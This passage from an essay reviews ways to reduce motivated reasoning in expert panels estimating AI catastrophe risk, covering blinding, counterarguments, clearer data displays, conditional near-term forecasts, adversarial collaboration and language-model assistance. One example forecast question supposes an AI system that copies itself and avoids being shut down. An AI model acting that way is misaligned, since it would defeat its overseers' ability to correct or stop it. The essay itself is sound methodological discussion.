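Some psychologists object that a surprising result can be a fair reason to doubt a study. Celniker replies that a sample of ten pairs doesn't become less adequate because of what it shows. This reply is convincing for questions about sample size, but less so for the scale's more general questions, such as how valid the results would be, where surprise might reasonably count.

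Fairer ratings also didn't fully lead to fairer beliefs. In the death penalty experiment, strong opponents who had rated the methods blind later found the study more credible than other strong opponents did, but the difference was smaller than their higher ratings would predict. Celniker doesn't know why, but one possibility is that people who have just made an impartial judgment feel entitled to dismiss the result once they see it.

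An organiser could guard against this by having experts commit to a likelihood ratio before they see the result. The organiser can then show each expert the probability this ratio implies, next to the expert's own revised estimate. An expert who wants to keep a different number would have to explain why.

Organisers would need to build blinding into the procedure, because people rarely choose it for themselves. Celniker cites a 2022 study in which participants thought they ought to avoid information that might bias them, but very few did so when they had the chance. Blinding also works only for results the experts haven't heard about. Specialists will already know the famous studies in their field, so it suits new or unpublished tests best.

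### Make everyone argue the other side

Organisers can also require each expert to write the best case against their own estimate, so that they have those arguments in mind when they settle on a number. Some classroom experiments have found that students who argue against their own position become less polarised, perhaps because people find arguments they thought of themselves especially persuasive. This advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to think of, so an expert who knows the other camp only by reputation may do better with a summary written by its members.

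Language models could supply the opposing case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change judged disputed factual claims. The experiment compared debates between AI systems arguing opposite sides with advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer only half the time. It found that debate helped people judge the claims.

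*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* points out that people often avoid disagreement because it is socially and emotionally difficult, which may not be true of disagreement with a machine. The improvement described in the title was in inaccurate predictions, but an organiser can't know beforehand which predictions those are, and a persuasive model might also talk someone out of a good one.

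Evidence from trained people suggests that any improvement will be modest. After two months, participants in the AI risk collaboration could state the other side's case well, but they still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Offering alternative interpretations can even do harm, as it seems to have done to the less numerate students in Ballarini and Sloman's experiment. Explicitly asking people to judge evidence on its quality may be safer, and it helped in one experiment on myside bias.

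### Display the data so that people can read it

Some apparent bias may simply come from evidence that is hard to read. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tried a clearer display of the numbers from Kahan's skin cream and gun control problems. They drew a line of the same length for each row of the table and shaded part of it green and the rest red. Readers could then compare the two proportions directly, without being distracted by the larger number of cases in one row.

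Among 1,000 American adults recruited online, 56% answered correctly with the lines and 43% with the table, a difference of 13 percentage points. Even with the lines, people did only a little better than if they had tossed a coin. The "75 percent greater accuracy" reported in the abstract is the increase in the odds of a correct answer, not in accuracy.

The lines helped no more with gun control than with skin cream, so the experiment shows that they aid reading but doesn't show that they reduce political bias. Yu and Opfer also registered their analysis plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants, so the plan is a weaker safeguard than usual.

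They found no sign that numeracy increased people's bias towards their political side. An unplanned analysis found that more numerate people did better when the data matched their prior beliefs, for both skin cream and guns. Group loyalty probably didn't cause that pattern, since people's standing in a group doesn't depend on their views about skin cream.

Most technical experts can read a table of four numbers, but they may have trouble with very small probabilities. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds than in percentages. A questionnaire could show each answer both ways, for example as "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000", and let experts correct their answers. Researchers would still need to test whether this makes experts' answers more consistent.

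### Ask about events that will happen soon

Organisers can make an estimate for 2100 partly checkable by also asking about an event in the next few years, and how the expert's long-range estimate would change depending on what happened. Suppose the question is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Two experts might give these invented answers:

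| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find this by 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 32% | 0.75% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 12% | 0.05% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For the concerned expert, it is 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 12%, or 20%. If an expert's overall estimate doesn't match the sum calculated from their other answers, the organiser can point out the inconsistency and ask the expert which number to change.

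By answering, each expert also commits to updating by a particular amount. If testers find such a system, the sceptic should raise the estimate about sixfold, from 0.12% to 0.75%. A sceptic who stays at 0.12% would have to explain what had changed since making the forecast. Tetlock's political experts gave such estimates and then updated less than they had implied they would, so the method may be better at exposing reluctance to update than at preventing it.

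Even if experts agreed on the near-term event, most of this gap would remain, since 32% and 0.75% are still far apart. In the AI risk collaboration, participants expected even one of the best such questions to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%. The question also needs to specify what the AI system does. Copying itself to an ordinary rented server would be much easier than breaking into a secured data centre, and experts who pictured different feats would be answering different questions.

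### When opponents run a study together

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing camps design a test together, say in advance what each side predicts, and publish the result jointly. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, complained in 2003 that scientific disputes conducted without such rules were needlessly acrimonious.

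In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had tried adversarial collaboration how it went. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied, mostly by survey. About 34% said the project had led to a change of belief, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory held under different conditions.

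Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to agree on methods before starting. But serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine only under particular circumstances. They recommended a neutral arbiter both sides trust, written agreements and predictions made in advance, and junior researchers who are less attached to either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

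No respondent said that the results favoured the other side's view more than their own, though somebody should have been on the losing side if any project produced a winner. Five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, that clear victories may be rare, or that motivated reasoning persists even in a carefully designed collaboration.

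The satisfaction figures probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey missed people who gave up or refused to start. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, two of the survey's three authors, have also taken part in such collaborations.

### A dispute that two camps did settle

One recent project brought two camps of researchers closer together. People who look at a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. The camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate it even more when the people shown are also a minority in the viewers' own society.

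Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that the claim rested on a single experiment with White American participants. The other camp thought that minority faces seem more numerous because they attract attention. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* defends this explanation by pointing out that participants overestimated White faces less than Black faces when either group made up 25% of a display.

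Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to extract each side's claims, identify the main disagreements and draft experiments. The human researchers then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied which ethnic group was the minority in the display and which was the minority where participants lived. Overestimation was greater when the same group was the minority in both. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

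Mellers and colleagues say that they didn't compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the project doesn't show that the language models were responsible for the outcome. The question was also unusually easy to settle. It concerned a quantity that researchers can measure in an afternoon, and they could vary the suspected cause and repeat the experiment if anyone doubted the result. Both camps could also state their predictions beforehand. Researchers can't run experiments on human extinction, and most of today's experts will be dead by the time the answer for 2100 is known.

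According to the encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration*, Tetlock expects little from the method in fields where the camps can't agree on how to test causal claims and have close ties to political actors who treat any concession as weakness. He expects the most from it in the "murky middle", where the conditions for a test are poor but not hopeless.

Parts of the AI risk debate seem to lie in that middle. The cybersecurity specialists who ended at 75% and 38% disagreed about whether a model that solves a difficult puzzle would also help in a real attack. Researchers could give volunteers the same model, set them tasks on a realistic practice network, and see whether puzzle scores predict how much it helps them. This could settle one of the numbers that go into a risk model, though not the overall chance of catastrophe.

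### Could a language model answer instead?

A language model is one possible replacement for a divided panel, since it has no colleagues to please and would be cheap to question thousands of times. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond like people to cues that encourage motivated reasoning. They reran four studies of American political opinion on ten models, most of them small and none among the strongest now available.

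The models didn't behave much like the original participants. Correlations between the models' average answers and the participants' ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, the model gave too few usable answers for a comparison.

The models' failure to copy human bias is a reason not to use them to predict how people will reason. It doesn't show that the models are impartial, because they could still have biases of their own. The original participants were also members of the public, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model could stand in for a specialist.

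Language models can do well on questions with checkable answers. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which models predicted the results of neuroscience research better than human experts did. A model can learn from thousands of published neuroscience results, but there have been no AI catastrophes of the kind the camps disagree about. On that subject, a model learns largely from what the camps have written, so its answer may partly reflect which camp wrote the most.

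Using language models to assist people looks more promising than using them to replace people, though the results are mixed. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that forecasters became more accurate when a language model assisted them. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, had teams check whether published social science findings could be reproduced. They found that teams assisted by a model did better than teams led by one, but no better than teams without one.

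### The cost of discounting a camp

Researchers have tried most of these remedies only on the public, usually in a single online session. Specialists may need the help less, because they know more and have practice in judging methods. But their careers may also depend on the answer, and changing the order of a questionnaire could then make little difference. An organiser could easily test this by randomly assigning half of a panel to rate new evidence blind and comparing the two halves' ratings.

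Giving less weight to experts from a camp that looks biased can change the pooled estimate more than one might expect. On a panel of one concerned expert and one sceptic, cutting the concerned expert's weight from a half to a quarter lowers the pooled estimate from 1.7% to 0.45%. An organiser who did this because of the expert's employer or friends would have divided the estimated risk by almost four without examining any arguments.

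People in a camp often know things that others don't. Safety researchers may have run the relevant tests, and engineers at AI companies may have seen how a system fails in use. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, many of the AI specialists had social ties to effective altruism, but they expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were closer to the truth. An organiser who had discounted them for those ties would have made the panel's forecasts of AI progress worse. An expert's past responses to evidence are a better reason to adjust the weight given to their estimates than the camp they belong to.
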